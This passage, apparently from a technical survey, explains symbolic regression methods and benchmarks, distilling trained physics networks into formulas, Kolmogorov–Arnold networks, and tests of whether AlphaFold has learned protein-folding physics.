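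The proof that symbolic regression is hard starts from a known hard problem, which is to decide whether a target can be reached by adding given whole numbers, using each as often as one likes. With 6, 10 and 15, one can reach 31 but not 29. The equivalent symbolic regression problem has a single data point, with inputs $x_1 = 6$, $x_2 = 10$ and $x_3 = 15$ and output 31, and allows only addition. The formula $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ fits exactly. If the output is 29, no formula fits exactly. A program that always found the best formula would therefore solve the addition problem too. The proof still works if constants are allowed, because a second data point with all inputs and the output equal to zero forces any added constant to be zero.

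*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) objects that sums like these are much simpler than the formulas scientists look for, and gives another proof for more complex expressions. Both results are about the worst case, so a search without guarantees may still find many real laws quickly.

### Other ways to search

Knowledge of physics can shrink the search before it starts. AI Feynman, a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, uses the units of the variables. In Newton's law of gravitation, the force F depends on two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, their distance r and the constant G. $Gm_1^2/r^2$ has the units of a force, and any unit-free combination of the four inputs depends only on $m_2/m_1$. So F divided by $Gm_1^2/r^2$ must be a function of $m_2/m_1$, which leaves the program to find a function of one variable instead of four. AI Feynman also trains a neural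 network on the data and uses it to test for symmetries. For instance, if the output depends on two positions only through their difference, that difference can replace both. The program then tries the remaining short formulas by brute force. According to Cranmer, brute force is possible because the program considers only a finite set of formulas, without arbitrary real constants.

In SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics), the researcher writes down a library of possible terms, and the program finds a weighted sum of them in which most weights are zero, so it does not search over trees. For an object cooling in a room, the library might contain 1, T, T² and sin T, where T is the object's temperature. Newton's law of cooling, $dT/dt = -k(T - T_{\text{room}})$, has weight $kT_{\text{room}}$ on 1, −k on T and zero on the other two. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026)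 points out that such a method can recover a formula only if the library can express it. For example, no weighted sum of the four terms above equals T/(1 + T).

Other researchers have trained transformers on billions of artificial formulas, each with data calculated from it. Given a new dataset, the model writes out a formula directly. This is fast, but Cranmer suspects that it suffers because similar formulas, even ones only one mutation apart such as x/y and x·y, can produce very different data.

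General language models can draw on scientific knowledge that the other methods lack. They receive a description of the problem, including the names of the variables, and propose the form of a formula, while a separate optimizer fits the constants (*Think like a Scientist*, 2026). *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several such systems. In LLM-SR, the model writes formulas as short Python functions and revises the ones that fit best. In LaSR, the model describes in words what successful formulas have in common, and these descriptions guide an evolutionary search with PySR.

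Some functions have no short formula to find. The Fresnel integral, which describes how light bends around an edge, is $C(x)=\int_0^x\cos(\pi t^2/2)\,dt$, and no finite combination of sines, exponentials and logarithms equals it. Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026), in *Vitrify Exact Learning*, gave seven programs 1,101 precise values of it for x between 0.2 and 2. Six of the resulting formulas fit the data to within 3.4%, but all seven were wrong by 27% to 167% by the time x reached 2.9. Irwin and colleagues, who work at the company Vitrify Labs, search for a differential equation instead. Once they fix the equation's order and the degree of its coefficients, this becomes a problem in linear algebra. Their program found

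$$x\,C''' - C'' + \pi^2x^3\,C' = 0$$

and solved it to recover the integral itself.

### How often programs recover known laws

The Fresnel formulas show why researchers measure exact recovery separately from numerical fit. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the simpler example of $x^2$ and $x^2+\log x$, which differ by less than 0.05% at $x = 100$. Slight noise in the data makes them indistinguishable there, although the logarithm may be scientifically important.

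The standard benchmark is SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues introduced in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). It includes more than 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with artificial data. *ParFam* (2023) explains SRBench's two main measures. The *symbolic solution rate* is the share of equations that a program recovers. The *accuracy solution rate* is the share for which R², the fraction of the variation in the data that the formula explains, exceeds 0.999.

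Irwin and colleagues compare their symbolic solution rates on the Feynman equations with those of AI Feynman, the best of the original methods when the data contain no noise:

| Noise in the data | AI Feynman | Vitrify Exact Learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 74.1% |
| Lowest level | 33.1% | 0.9% |
| Middle level | 13.0% | 0.9% |
| Highest level | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Some caution is needed with the 74.1%, because the developers knew these equations while they built the program. They later froze the code and generated 132 new test functions. The program recovered 50 of them, and PySR with 14 extra functions recovered 23. Noise is the larger problem for both methods in the table, and it harms exact recovery much more than numerical fit. *EditSR* (2026) reports that its own method has an accuracy solution rate close to 80% at every noise level, and that the symbolic solution rates of some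 competitors fall faster than their accuracy.

Real measurements are a harder test. Cranmer collected nine laws that scientists first found empirically, including Kepler's third law and Hubble's law, and used the original data where they were easy to obtain. He gave each of six programs five attempts per law. PySR recovered seven laws in all five attempts, while a pretrained transformer recovered none. All six programs missed Planck's law of radiation and the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen. PySR is Cranmer's own program, and he counted a law as recovered if it appeared anywhere on a program's list of candidates.

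An update of SRBench gives a bleaker picture. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, ran 25 programs, including PySR, on 12 small datasets from physics and astronomy. Only one program recovered a known law. This was ITEA, which found Leavitt's law relating the brightness of certain pulsating stars to their period. For Kepler's law, which states that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance a from the Sun, the closest formula was

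$$1.98\tanh(0.66\,a-0.56)+0.78.$$

The formula's R² rounds to 1.00 on data for six planets. But its hyperbolic tangent levels off while real orbital periods keep growing with distance, so the formula must fail for planets far enough from the Sun.

Differences in method may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Aldeia and colleagues gave each program one processor core, whereas Cranmer had allowed eight. Aldeia's group also rescaled all the data beforehand, which turns a short law like Kepler's into a longer formula with more constants. Success on standard problems is also a weak guide to success elsewhere. *cp3-bench* (2024) found that most programs did poorly on problems from cosmology, and that their results on standard datasets did not predict which would do well.

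### Equations that a language model may remember

A language model may have already memorized the law that a benchmark tests. Shojaee and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on 100 of the Feynman problems. Its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which looks more like recall than a gradual search. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) also warns that high scores on SRBench may partly reflect memorization.

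LLM-SRBench has 239 problems designed to prevent this. For 111 of them, Shojaee and colleagues rearranged Feynman's equations to make one of the inputs the output. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, could become a formula for distance, $r=\sqrt{Gm_1m_2/F}$. They dropped rearranged problems that a language model could solve without seeing data. The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction rate might contain the standard term $-kA^2$, where A is a concentration, and an invented term such as $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$. The language model GPT-4o proposed the invented terms and checked that they were new, and two experts judged whether the resulting equations were plausible.

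GPT-4o also judges the answers. It removes the constants from both formulas and decides whether the forms are equivalent, so a formula with the right form and wrong constants still counts. On 130 sampled problems, it agreed with human judges 94.6% of the time. A separate measure of fit counts the problems for which every test prediction is within 10% of the true value. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the two systems described above scored:

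| Problems | LLM-SR: right form | LLM-SR: within 10% | LaSR: right form | LaSR: within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged equations | 31.5% | 39.6% | 6.3% | 50.5% |
| Chemistry | 11.1% | 52.8% | 2.8% | 38.9% |
| Biology | 16.7% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| Physics | 9.9% | 36.4% | 9.9% | 31.8% |
| Materials science | 20.2% | 88.3% | 28.1% | 72.0% |

On the rearranged equations, LaSR fitted more problems than LLM-SR but found the right form only a fifth as often. Across systems, however, finding the right form more often went with better predictions on data outside the training range.

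The benchmark does not completely prevent models from relying on memory. Without any data, GPT-4o-mini gave the right form for 7.2% of the rearranged equations. It scored zero on the invented problems in every field except physics, where it reached 4.5%. *A-SR* (2026) notes that rearranged equations can keep recognizable algebraic patterns and that the problem descriptions can also give hints.

Results from 2026 show little progress on recovering a formula's exact form. In May, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reported symbolic accuracy below 10% for the methods it compared. It used GPT-5 as the judge and changed the instructions to prevent a common judging error, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 31.5% from 2025.

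Numerical fit has improved more clearly. In October, *L2G-SR* (2026) reported the best results to date on all five parts of the benchmark with two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Its main comparison uses a stricter threshold, which requires every prediction to be within 1% of the true value, but does not assess whether the formulas have the right form. At that threshold, LLM-SR with the Llama model had solved 60% of the materials problems and 6.8% of the physics problems. Both language models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest systems could recover.

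## What is lost when a trained physics network is replaced by a formula

Symbolic regression works best with a handful of inputs, but a system of eight moving particles has dozens of positions, velocities and masses. In *distillation into a formula*, researchers address this by first training a network on the data, then running symbolic regression on the network's outputs or on quantities it computes along the way. The formula's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the network, while its accuracy is how closely it matches the data. A formula can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

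### A network built like Newtonian mechanics

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues tried the method on simulated particles that attract or repel one another. They trained a *graph network* to predict each particle's acceleration in three steps:

1. An *edge function* takes the properties of two particles and produces a list of numbers, the *message* from one particle to the other.
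2. The network adds up all the messages that a particle receives.
3. A *node function* takes this sum and the particle's own properties, and produces the acceleration.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure as the network. A force acts between each pair of particles, the forces on a particle add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. But the training data doesn't label the messages as forces, and a network with 100 numbers per message can spread one force over many of those numbers.

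To prevent this, the group added a sparsity penalty. Apart from a small penalty on the weights, training minimized

$$\frac{1}{N_v}\sum_i |a_i-\hat a_i| \;+\; \frac{0.01}{N_e}\sum_k |e_k|,$$

where $a_i$ and $\hat a_i$ are the true and predicted accelerations of the $N_v$ particles and $e_k$ are the messages between the $N_e$ pairs. A message component that hardly improves the predictions costs more than it saves, so training shrinks it toward zero. In a two-dimensional simulation, two components should survive.

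The group then recorded the edge function's inputs and outputs for 5,000 examples and ran symbolic regression on the component that varied most. The same method can be applied to the node function, and the two formulas together replace the network. Fitting the functions separately makes the search much smaller. If each function has a billion candidate formulas, a search for both at once would have to cover 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches would cover two billion candidates in total. Symbolic regression run directly on the data for six particles returned a meaningless equation that fitted poorly.

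### Why the messages only resemble forces

Suppose that two particles push a third with forces (3, 1) and (1, −2), so that the net force is (4, −1). The network could use these forces as its messages, or it could turn every force (a, b) into the message (a + b, a − b). The messages would then be (4, 2) and (−1, 3), which sum to (3, 5). The node function can recover the net force exactly, because half the sum of 3 and 5 is 4 and half their difference is −1. Both networks make the same predictions, so training does not favor the one whose messages are forces.

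Most other encodings fail because the network adds the messages before it decodes them. If messages were squares, forces of 3 and 1 along a line would give 9 + 1 = 10, and so would forces of −3 and 1, although the net forces are 4 and −2. Cranmer and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Write φ for the node function and set mass aside. For a single message, φ(e) must equal the force f. For two messages it must equal the net force, so

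$$\varphi(e_1+e_2)=f_1+f_2=\varphi(e_1)+\varphi(e_2).$$

This makes φ linear. If messages have as many components as forces, φ is also invertible, and each message is a linear transformation of the true force. The argument assumes that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, but real networks only approximate this.

A formula from the two-dimensional spring simulation shows such a mixture. Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles, r is the total distance, and the springs have a natural length of 1. With its terms grouped by direction, the message was

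$$0.60\left(1-\frac1r\right)\Delta x+\left(1.36-\frac{1.37}{r}\right)\Delta y-0.0025,$$

which is nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The components of a spring force are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r), so the message is 0.60 times one plus 1.36 times the other. A physicist can read off how the force depends on distance. The formula does not give the strength of the force, because that also depends on how the node function decodes the message.

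The transformation can differ between receiving particles, which can hide a variable. Gravity is proportional to both masses, but the formula the group recovered for an inverse-square attraction contained only the sending particle's mass. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) repeated the experiment in *SymTorch* and again found the receiver's mass missing. They explain that the edge function can compute accelerations instead of forces. The receiver's mass then cancels out, and the node function only has to pass the total on. No amount of prediction data can distinguish a network that does this from one that computes forces, so the formula does not show that gravity depends on both masses in the same way.

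### Which force laws the method recovered

The 2020 study compared four network designs on four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. The 2026 study used only two dimensions but examined two message components for each law, so both scores are out of eight:

| Restriction on the messages | Laws recovered, Cranmer and colleagues | Components recovered, Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 components) | 0 | 4 |
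| Sparsity penalty | 6 | 6 |
| Gaussian penalty | 4 | 4 |
| Only as many components as dimensions | 8 | 8 |
| Components removed gradually in training | – | 8 |

The Gaussian penalty treats each component as a random draw and penalizes any departure from a standard bell curve. The 2026 scores are somewhat generous because they include formulas that have a small extra constant or lack one of the two coordinates.

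With the sparsity penalty, the 2020 networks yielded the laws for springs and for attractions proportional to 1/r and 1/r², but failed on electric charges in both two and three dimensions. The true forces explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the messages in the electric-charge networks, compared with at least 97.7% for the other three laws. The method also recovered a force that switches on abruptly at a distance of 2, because the formula search could use an "if" operation.

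Prediction error did not reveal these failures. On two-dimensional springs, the error was 0.047 for the unrestricted network, 0.045 for the one with a sparsity penalty and 0.046 for the one with two-component messages, yet symbolic regression recovered the law only from the two restricted networks.

### The dark matter formula

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the group wanted to predict the *overdensity* δ around each halo, which is the fraction by which the local density exceeds the average. They used 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and connected every pair within about 150 million light years of each other.

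After training with the sparsity penalty, only one of the 100 message components still varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on the edge and node functions gave

$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,d_{ij})^{C_7}},$$

where $M_i$ is the mass of a halo, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos and the $C$s are fitted constants. The average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand and 0.421 for a constant. The hand-designed formula adds up all mass within a fixed radius. The new one does something similar, because its exponent $C_7$ is about 20. With such a high exponent, a neighbor counts almost fully up to a certain distance and hardly at all 20% farther out.

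For an out-of-distribution test, the group removed every halo with δ above 1, about 20% of the data, and repeated the whole procedure. They obtained a formula of the same form and fitted its constants to the remaining halos:

| Average error | Training halos | Removed halos (δ > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on the training halos but 37% lower on the denser halos, which had been removed from the training data. On the removed halos, the network's predictions were off by 0.142 on average and the formula's by 0.0892, so the two sets of predictions must differ from each other by at least 0.053 on average. The formula was therefore clearly unfaithful to the network on these halos, but more accurate. This is one split of one dataset, and both models had been fitted to the training halos,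 so the network's advantage on those may include some overfitting.

### When an unfaithful formula predicts better

A network's output is the true relation plus the network's own errors. A short formula cannot reproduce all of those errors, so if its form is right, replacing the network removes them. The benefit is largest outside the training range. Many networks, including these, are built from straight pieces and continue in a straight line beyond the last example. If the true relation is y = x² and the training inputs run from 0 to 2, the network leaves this range with a slope of about 4 and predicts about 16 at x = 5. The formula x² gives the correct value, 25, so the difference of about 9 is the network's error.

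If the formula has the wrong form, replacing the network loses fidelity that was worth keeping. For example, the hyperbolic tangent that one program fitted to Kepler's law would fail for distant planets. A true relation may also be too intricate for a short formula. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2025), in *Teaching the Teacher*, report that an ordinary network explained 84% of the variation in the strength of concrete samples, while direct symbolic regression explained 10%. For house prices in California, the figures were 77% and 43%.

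Tan and colleagues found that replacing part of a trained network with formulas made its predictions worse on the trajectory it was trained on but better on new ones. They used the Lorenz equations, which describe chaotic motion in three variables. They turned one simulated trajectory into ten measured quantities, each a random mixture of the three variables, and trained a network to compress the ten back to three and predict how they change. They then replaced the predicting part with three formulas. On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the network had a mean squared error of 8.18 and the formulas had 15.65. Retraining the compression step with the formulas in place reduced their error to 12.66. Averaged over 200 trajectories with new starting points, the formulas had substantially lower errors than the network, with or without retraining.

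The three recovered formulas were not the true Lorenz equations written in different coordinates. The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two variables, and no linear change of coordinates can alter that, but two of the recovered formulas contain products of three. A formula can therefore generalize better than its network without being the true law.

### Gravitation from the solar system

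In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used real orbits instead of simulated particles. They took NASA's positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and validated it on the last three. It was not given the masses and had to learn one number for each body along with the force.

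The group built more physics into this network than the 2020 study had. The network divided the total force on each body by that body's learned mass, as Newton's second law requires, and made the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, as the third law requires. Because the division by mass was fixed, the network could not use an arbitrary mixture of the force components, and the receiving body's mass could not disappear. Random rotations of the data during training discouraged the network from treating any direction as special.

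Symbolic regression tested more than a hundred million formulas on 500 data points. The one with the best balance of error and complexity was

$$\vec F=-\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r,$$

which is Newton's law of gravitation. It predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months.

The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. Replacing the network's edge function, which computes the force, with the formula and refitting the masses reduced the error to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The edge function had been slightly wrong, and training had adjusted the masses to compensate. The remaining errors were mostly for bodies such as small moons, whose masses are hard to infer because they barely affect the other orbits in the data.

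Lemos and colleagues state that they could recover the law of gravitation only because they had assumed Newton's other laws and spherical symmetry. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict orbits without such assumptions. After the model was further trained on forces, symbolic regression produced a different, incorrect law of gravitation for each sample of galaxies. The same procedure did find Newton's law when the model received the true state of the system. Few groups have tested the method on new problems. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review published seven years after the first results, cites examples of recovered laws only from Cranmer and his co-authors.

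### Where the losses arise

Some information is lost before anyone searches for a formula, when the network compresses its messages into fewer numbers. This adds almost no error if the restriction suits the problem, as in the spring results, where the errors were 0.045 to 0.047. The Gaussian penalty, by contrast, raised the error on the same springs to 1.7. Tan and colleagues measured this loss separately in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compressed the inputs of some of its layers to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, and replaced the layers with formulas relating these numbers. For comparison, they applied the same compression but kept the original layers. At most settings, both versions became worse at predicting text by nearly the same amount, so compression caused most of the damage.

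Joining the fitted parts adds further error. The network approximates the data, each formula approximates one part of the network, and the node formula receives inputs that are already slightly wrong. Cranmer and colleagues therefore kept only the form of the dark matter formula and refitted all its constants to the original data. This makes the formula more accurate but less faithful to the network, since the constants no longer come from it. In simulations over time, small errors also accumulate from step to step. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), the formula that best matched the rates of change had a complexity of 30, but one with a complexity of 23 predicted whole trajectories better.

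A third difficulty is that the formula can change when the training does. With the Gaussian penalty, the 2020 networks yielded the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law, and the 2026 networks did the reverse. The search program also matters. PySR recovered the spring law from a three-dimensional network with this penalty, but another program, Eureqa, returned 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which lacks the correct dependence on distance. Someone who didn't already know the right law could not tell from a single run which formula to trust.

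Finally, a network may compute something that has no short formula. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) replaces networks that predict properties of molecules and materials with explicit formulas, many of which have hundreds of coefficients. In one case, cutting the formula from 397 terms to 304 raised the error by 82%, from 0.00269 to 0.00490 electronvolts. People can calculate with a 304-term formula, but they are unlikely to learn much from reading it.

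Researchers can sometimes make a network easier to imitate with a formula. Dhar and colleagues found that ordinary networks react too sharply to small changes in their inputs for a simple formula to follow. On the California house-price data, the average sensitivity was 35 for the network and 0.6 for a formula fitted directly to the data. They penalized this sensitivity during training and then distilled the smoother networks into formulas. Across 20 datasets with 50 trials each, these formulas explained on average 5.3 percentage points more of the variation than formulas from ordinary networks. The smoother networks were often less accurate, however. With a moderate penalty, the house-price network explained 56% of the variation instead of 77%.

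Another option is to fit a formula to the network only near one chosen input. Such a formula can explain the network's prediction for that input, but it is not a law. Tan and colleagues compared these local formulas with local straight-line approximations on eight datasets, and the formulas matched the network's predictions more closely on all the measures they used.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and their named curves

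Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which appeared earlier as a way to study knot data, are an attempt to make the network readable from the start. In an ordinary network each connection multiplies its input by a number. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network each connection applies a curve that it has learned, and each node simply adds up what arrives:

$$y_j=\sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i).$$

The curves are usually *splines*, smooth chains of short polynomial pieces that can take almost any shape. For y = sin x₁ + x₂², one layer with two curves is enough, a sine and a parabola. Products take two layers. Since

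$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\left[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\right],$$

the first layer can form the sum and the difference with straight lines, and the second can apply parabolas. The design takes its name from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that every continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable.

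To obtain a formula, the software must replace each spline with a named function. *KAN-SR* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The software samples each curve over the range of inputs it receives, then fits every function in a library to those samples, stretching and shifting each function as needed. A sine, for example, is fitted as a·sin(bx + c) + d. The software picks the best match for each curve, combines the matches layer by layer, simplifies the result and adjusts the constants once more.

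The choice of formula is often close to arbitrary, because different functions can be nearly equal over a short range. Between −0.5 and 0.5, cos x and 1 − x²/2 never differ by more than 0.003, but at x = 3 they are −0.99 and −3.5. If the training data covers only the short range, a program that picks the wrong function will fit the data almost as well, but its formula will fail elsewhere.

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, identify a second problem. The standard method picks a function for each curve separately, so it ignores how an error in one affects the rest of the network. On equations from Feynman's lectures, small changes in the training settings often produced different formulas. Their alternative inserts each candidate function into the network, briefly retrains the whole network, and keeps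 the candidate that gives the lowest overall error. This reduced the median test error across training settings by up to 99.8%, but it is slow because it retrains the network for every candidate on every curve.

Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, measured how much of a trained network could be converted into formulas. Their measure, *symbolic fidelity*, is the share of active curves that a sum of a few named functions can match within a set tolerance. They compared standard networks with their own version, S2KAN, which can use named functions during training and switches off those it does not need. The strict test below allows one named function per curve and requires R² of at least 0.9999, while the lenient test allows three and requires at least 0.99.

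| Quantity to predict | Accuracy (R²), standard | Accuracy (R²), S2KAN | Strict test, standard | Strict test, S2KAN | Lenient test, standard | Lenient test, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an airfoil | 0.911 | 0.912 | 10.5% | 22.4% | 59.6% | 91.3% |
| Strength of concrete | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.2% | 94.4% |
| Output of a power plant | 0.932 | 0.937 | 0.0% | 35.5% | 74.5% | 92.9% |
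| Critical temperature of superconductors | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 33.9% | 65.9% |

On three of the four datasets, no single named function fit any curve in the typical standard network closely enough to pass the strict test, so replacing the curves with such functions would have noticeably changed all of them. S2KAN did better throughout, with little or no loss of accuracy, though the measure favors it somewhat because its training library can overlap with the functions used in the test. Even when every curve in a network is a named function, the combined formula can be unreadable.

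On the concrete data, too, the less accurate model made more plausible predictions. Concrete normally gains strength as it ages, but the standard networks predicted a drop in strength of more than 1 megapascal for 63.5% of recipes. S2KAN predicted such a drop for 8.8%, although its average error was higher.

Making the curves more readable removed the chaos from the typical model of a simulated ecosystem with a plant, a herbivore and a carnivore. The simulated populations change chaotically, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast the two paths separate, and its true value here is 0.00814. Standard networks had a median of 0.00666. S2KAN at its default setting cut the number of parameters from 405 to a median of 87.5, and three named functions could match every active curve in the typical network to an R² of 0.9999.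 Its error in predicting the next step was still only 0.00027, but its median exponent was 0.00001.

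## Whether protein structure predictors have yielded principles of folding

Researchers could extract Newton's law of gravitation from a trained network partly because they had built other laws of mechanics into it. Protein structure predictors are far larger and learn mostly from examples. The best known, AlphaFold, is a series of Google DeepMind models that often predict a protein's shape about as accurately as experiments can measure it. Nobody has turned AlphaFold's learned function into a formula, but many researchers have tested whether it contains the physics of folding.

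### Three questions about folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called *residues*, that folds into a particular structure. One can ask which structure a sequence adopts, why that structure is stable, and what path the chain takes to reach it. A complete table of sequences and their structures would answer only the first question.

A widely accepted hypothesis of the biochemist Christian Anfinsen links the first two. It holds that a protein folds into the structure with the lowest free energy, and that this structure depends on the protein's sequence. In principle, a program could calculate the energy of every possible structure and pick the lowest. But if each residue in a chain of 100 had only three possible positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ structures, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A program therefore needs a good way to score structures and a way to search among them without checking every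 one.

AlphaFold2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, takes a protein's sequence and a *multiple sequence alignment*, in which the sequences of related proteins are lined up residue by residue. It can also take known structures of up to four related proteins, called *templates*. It predicts the positions of the atoms and gives two estimates of its own accuracy, pLDDT for each residue and pTM for the overall shape.

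The alignment contains indirect evidence about the structure. For example, a positively charged residue at position 20 may touch a negatively charged one at position 75. If a mutation makes the first residue negative, the two repel, and a second mutation at position 75 can restore the attraction. Across many related proteins, the two positions tend to change together, which is called *coevolution*. A program can infer from this that they are close in space, without calculating any forces. In AlphaFold2, a network of 48 blocks called the Evoformer processes the alignment, and a second part, the structure module, produces the coordinates.

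### A learned energy function

AlphaFold2 is much less accurate without an alignment of related sequences, although a real protein folds without one. To explain this, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggested that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function, which scores how well a sequence fits a structure. On their account, AlphaFold uses the related sequences to find a starting structure near the best one, and its later stages improve that starting structure locally. By "energy" they mean a function that has its optimum near the real structure and roughly tracks how likely the protein is to adopt a given shape, not a literal thermodynamic free energy.

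To test this, they removed the alignment and supplied starting points themselves. They gave AlphaFold a sequence together with a *decoy*, a candidate structure of varying quality, in place of a template. They hid the decoy's own sequence and most of its side-chain atoms, because AlphaFold became overconfident when the decoy's sequence closely matched the target. They then calculated

$$\text{score}=\text{pLDDT}\times\text{pTM}\times\text{TM}(\text{decoy},\text{output}).$$

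The TM-score measures how similar two structures are. It is 1 for identical structures, and a value above 0.5 usually means they share the same overall fold. The score includes this factor because AlphaFold's confidence applies to its output, which may differ from the decoy. With a pLDDT of 0.9 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and a pTM of 0.8, a decoy that AlphaFold barely changes, with a TM-score of 0.95, scores 0.68, compared with 0.36 if the TM-score is 0.5.

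The main dataset had 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. Roney and Ovchinnikov compared AlphaFold with DeepAccNet, a network built to judge protein structures, and with the energy function of Rosetta, a program whose developers wrote the function by hand:

| Scoring method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 0.925 | 0.933 |
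| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without an alignment or a template to work from, AlphaFold produced predictions for these proteins that averaged a TM-score of only 0.408. It could identify good structures that it could not find, as the hypothesis predicts. On proteins that were new to it, it also outperformed every scoring method entered in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind structure-prediction contest.

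Roney and Ovchinnikov then tried to replace the missing search. They connected two copies of AlphaFold, so that one proposed structures and the other scored them, and adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, compared with an ordinary run on a single sequence. In other cases the search got stuck on poor structures, but those structures had low confidence scores.

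Roney and Ovchinnikov's experiment shows that AlphaFold can be used to assess whether a sequence and a structure belong together. A model could learn to do this from statistical regularities in known structures, without learning the forces that produce them. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than "Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics", the headline of a commentary on the paper in *Physics*, a magazine of the American Physical Society.

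Designed proteins also support the hypothesis. They have no evolutionary relatives, so coevolution cannot help, yet AlphaFold is very good at judging whether a design will fold as intended. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), the protein researcher Carlos Outeiral writes that screening designs with AlphaFold raised their success rate roughly tenfold. He adds that designers favor idealized shapes that are easy to find, which almost eliminates the search problem.

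*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold's scores correlate with how strongly various proteins bind to the protein LC8. It concludes that AlphaFold has probably learned an energy function, but that this function is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima, where a protein's structure is stable.

### Proteins with two structures

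Fold-switching proteins allow a stricter test because each has two well-established structures. An energy function should score both well and the more stable one better. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 predictions for 92 such proteins with AlphaFold3 and several versions of AlphaFold2. They obtained both structures for 32 proteins, or 35%, although most of the structures were probably in the training data. For seven such proteins outside the training data, about 280,000 more predictions produced the alternative structure only once.

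AlphaFold2 predicted the lower-energy structure more accurately and more confidently in half of the cases, as expected by chance. With the most successful sampling method, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known structure, but the share was nearly 70% among the predictions ranked highest by confidence.

A protein often switches structure because it binds another molecule, so which structure is more stable can depend on its surroundings. Chakravarty and colleagues included many of these binding partners in some of their runs, but this added few successes. The results are therefore evidence against AlphaFold having an energy function that covers a protein's whole range of structures, though it may still score small changes around one structure well.

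### Predicted paths and chain length

Structure predictors reach their answers in steps, so the structures saved at each step form a trajectory that can be compared with real folding. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, made this comparison for eight programs and 170 proteins with measured folding behavior. Ninety of the proteins fold in a single step, and 80 pass through a partly folded intermediate. The group generated 10 or 200 trajectories per protein for seven programs, and DeepMind supplied one per protein for AlphaFold2. They classed a trajectory as single-step if the contacts between the protein's helices and strands all formed at about the same time.

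The best of the seven programs, RoseTTAFold, scored 0.675 at separating the two groups of proteins. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen single-step protein ranks above a randomly chosen multistep one, so guessing gives 0.5. Chain length, the number of residues, contains no information about the sequence but scored 0.739. AlphaFold2 classified 61% of proteins correctly, averaged over the two groups, compared with 66% for chain length.

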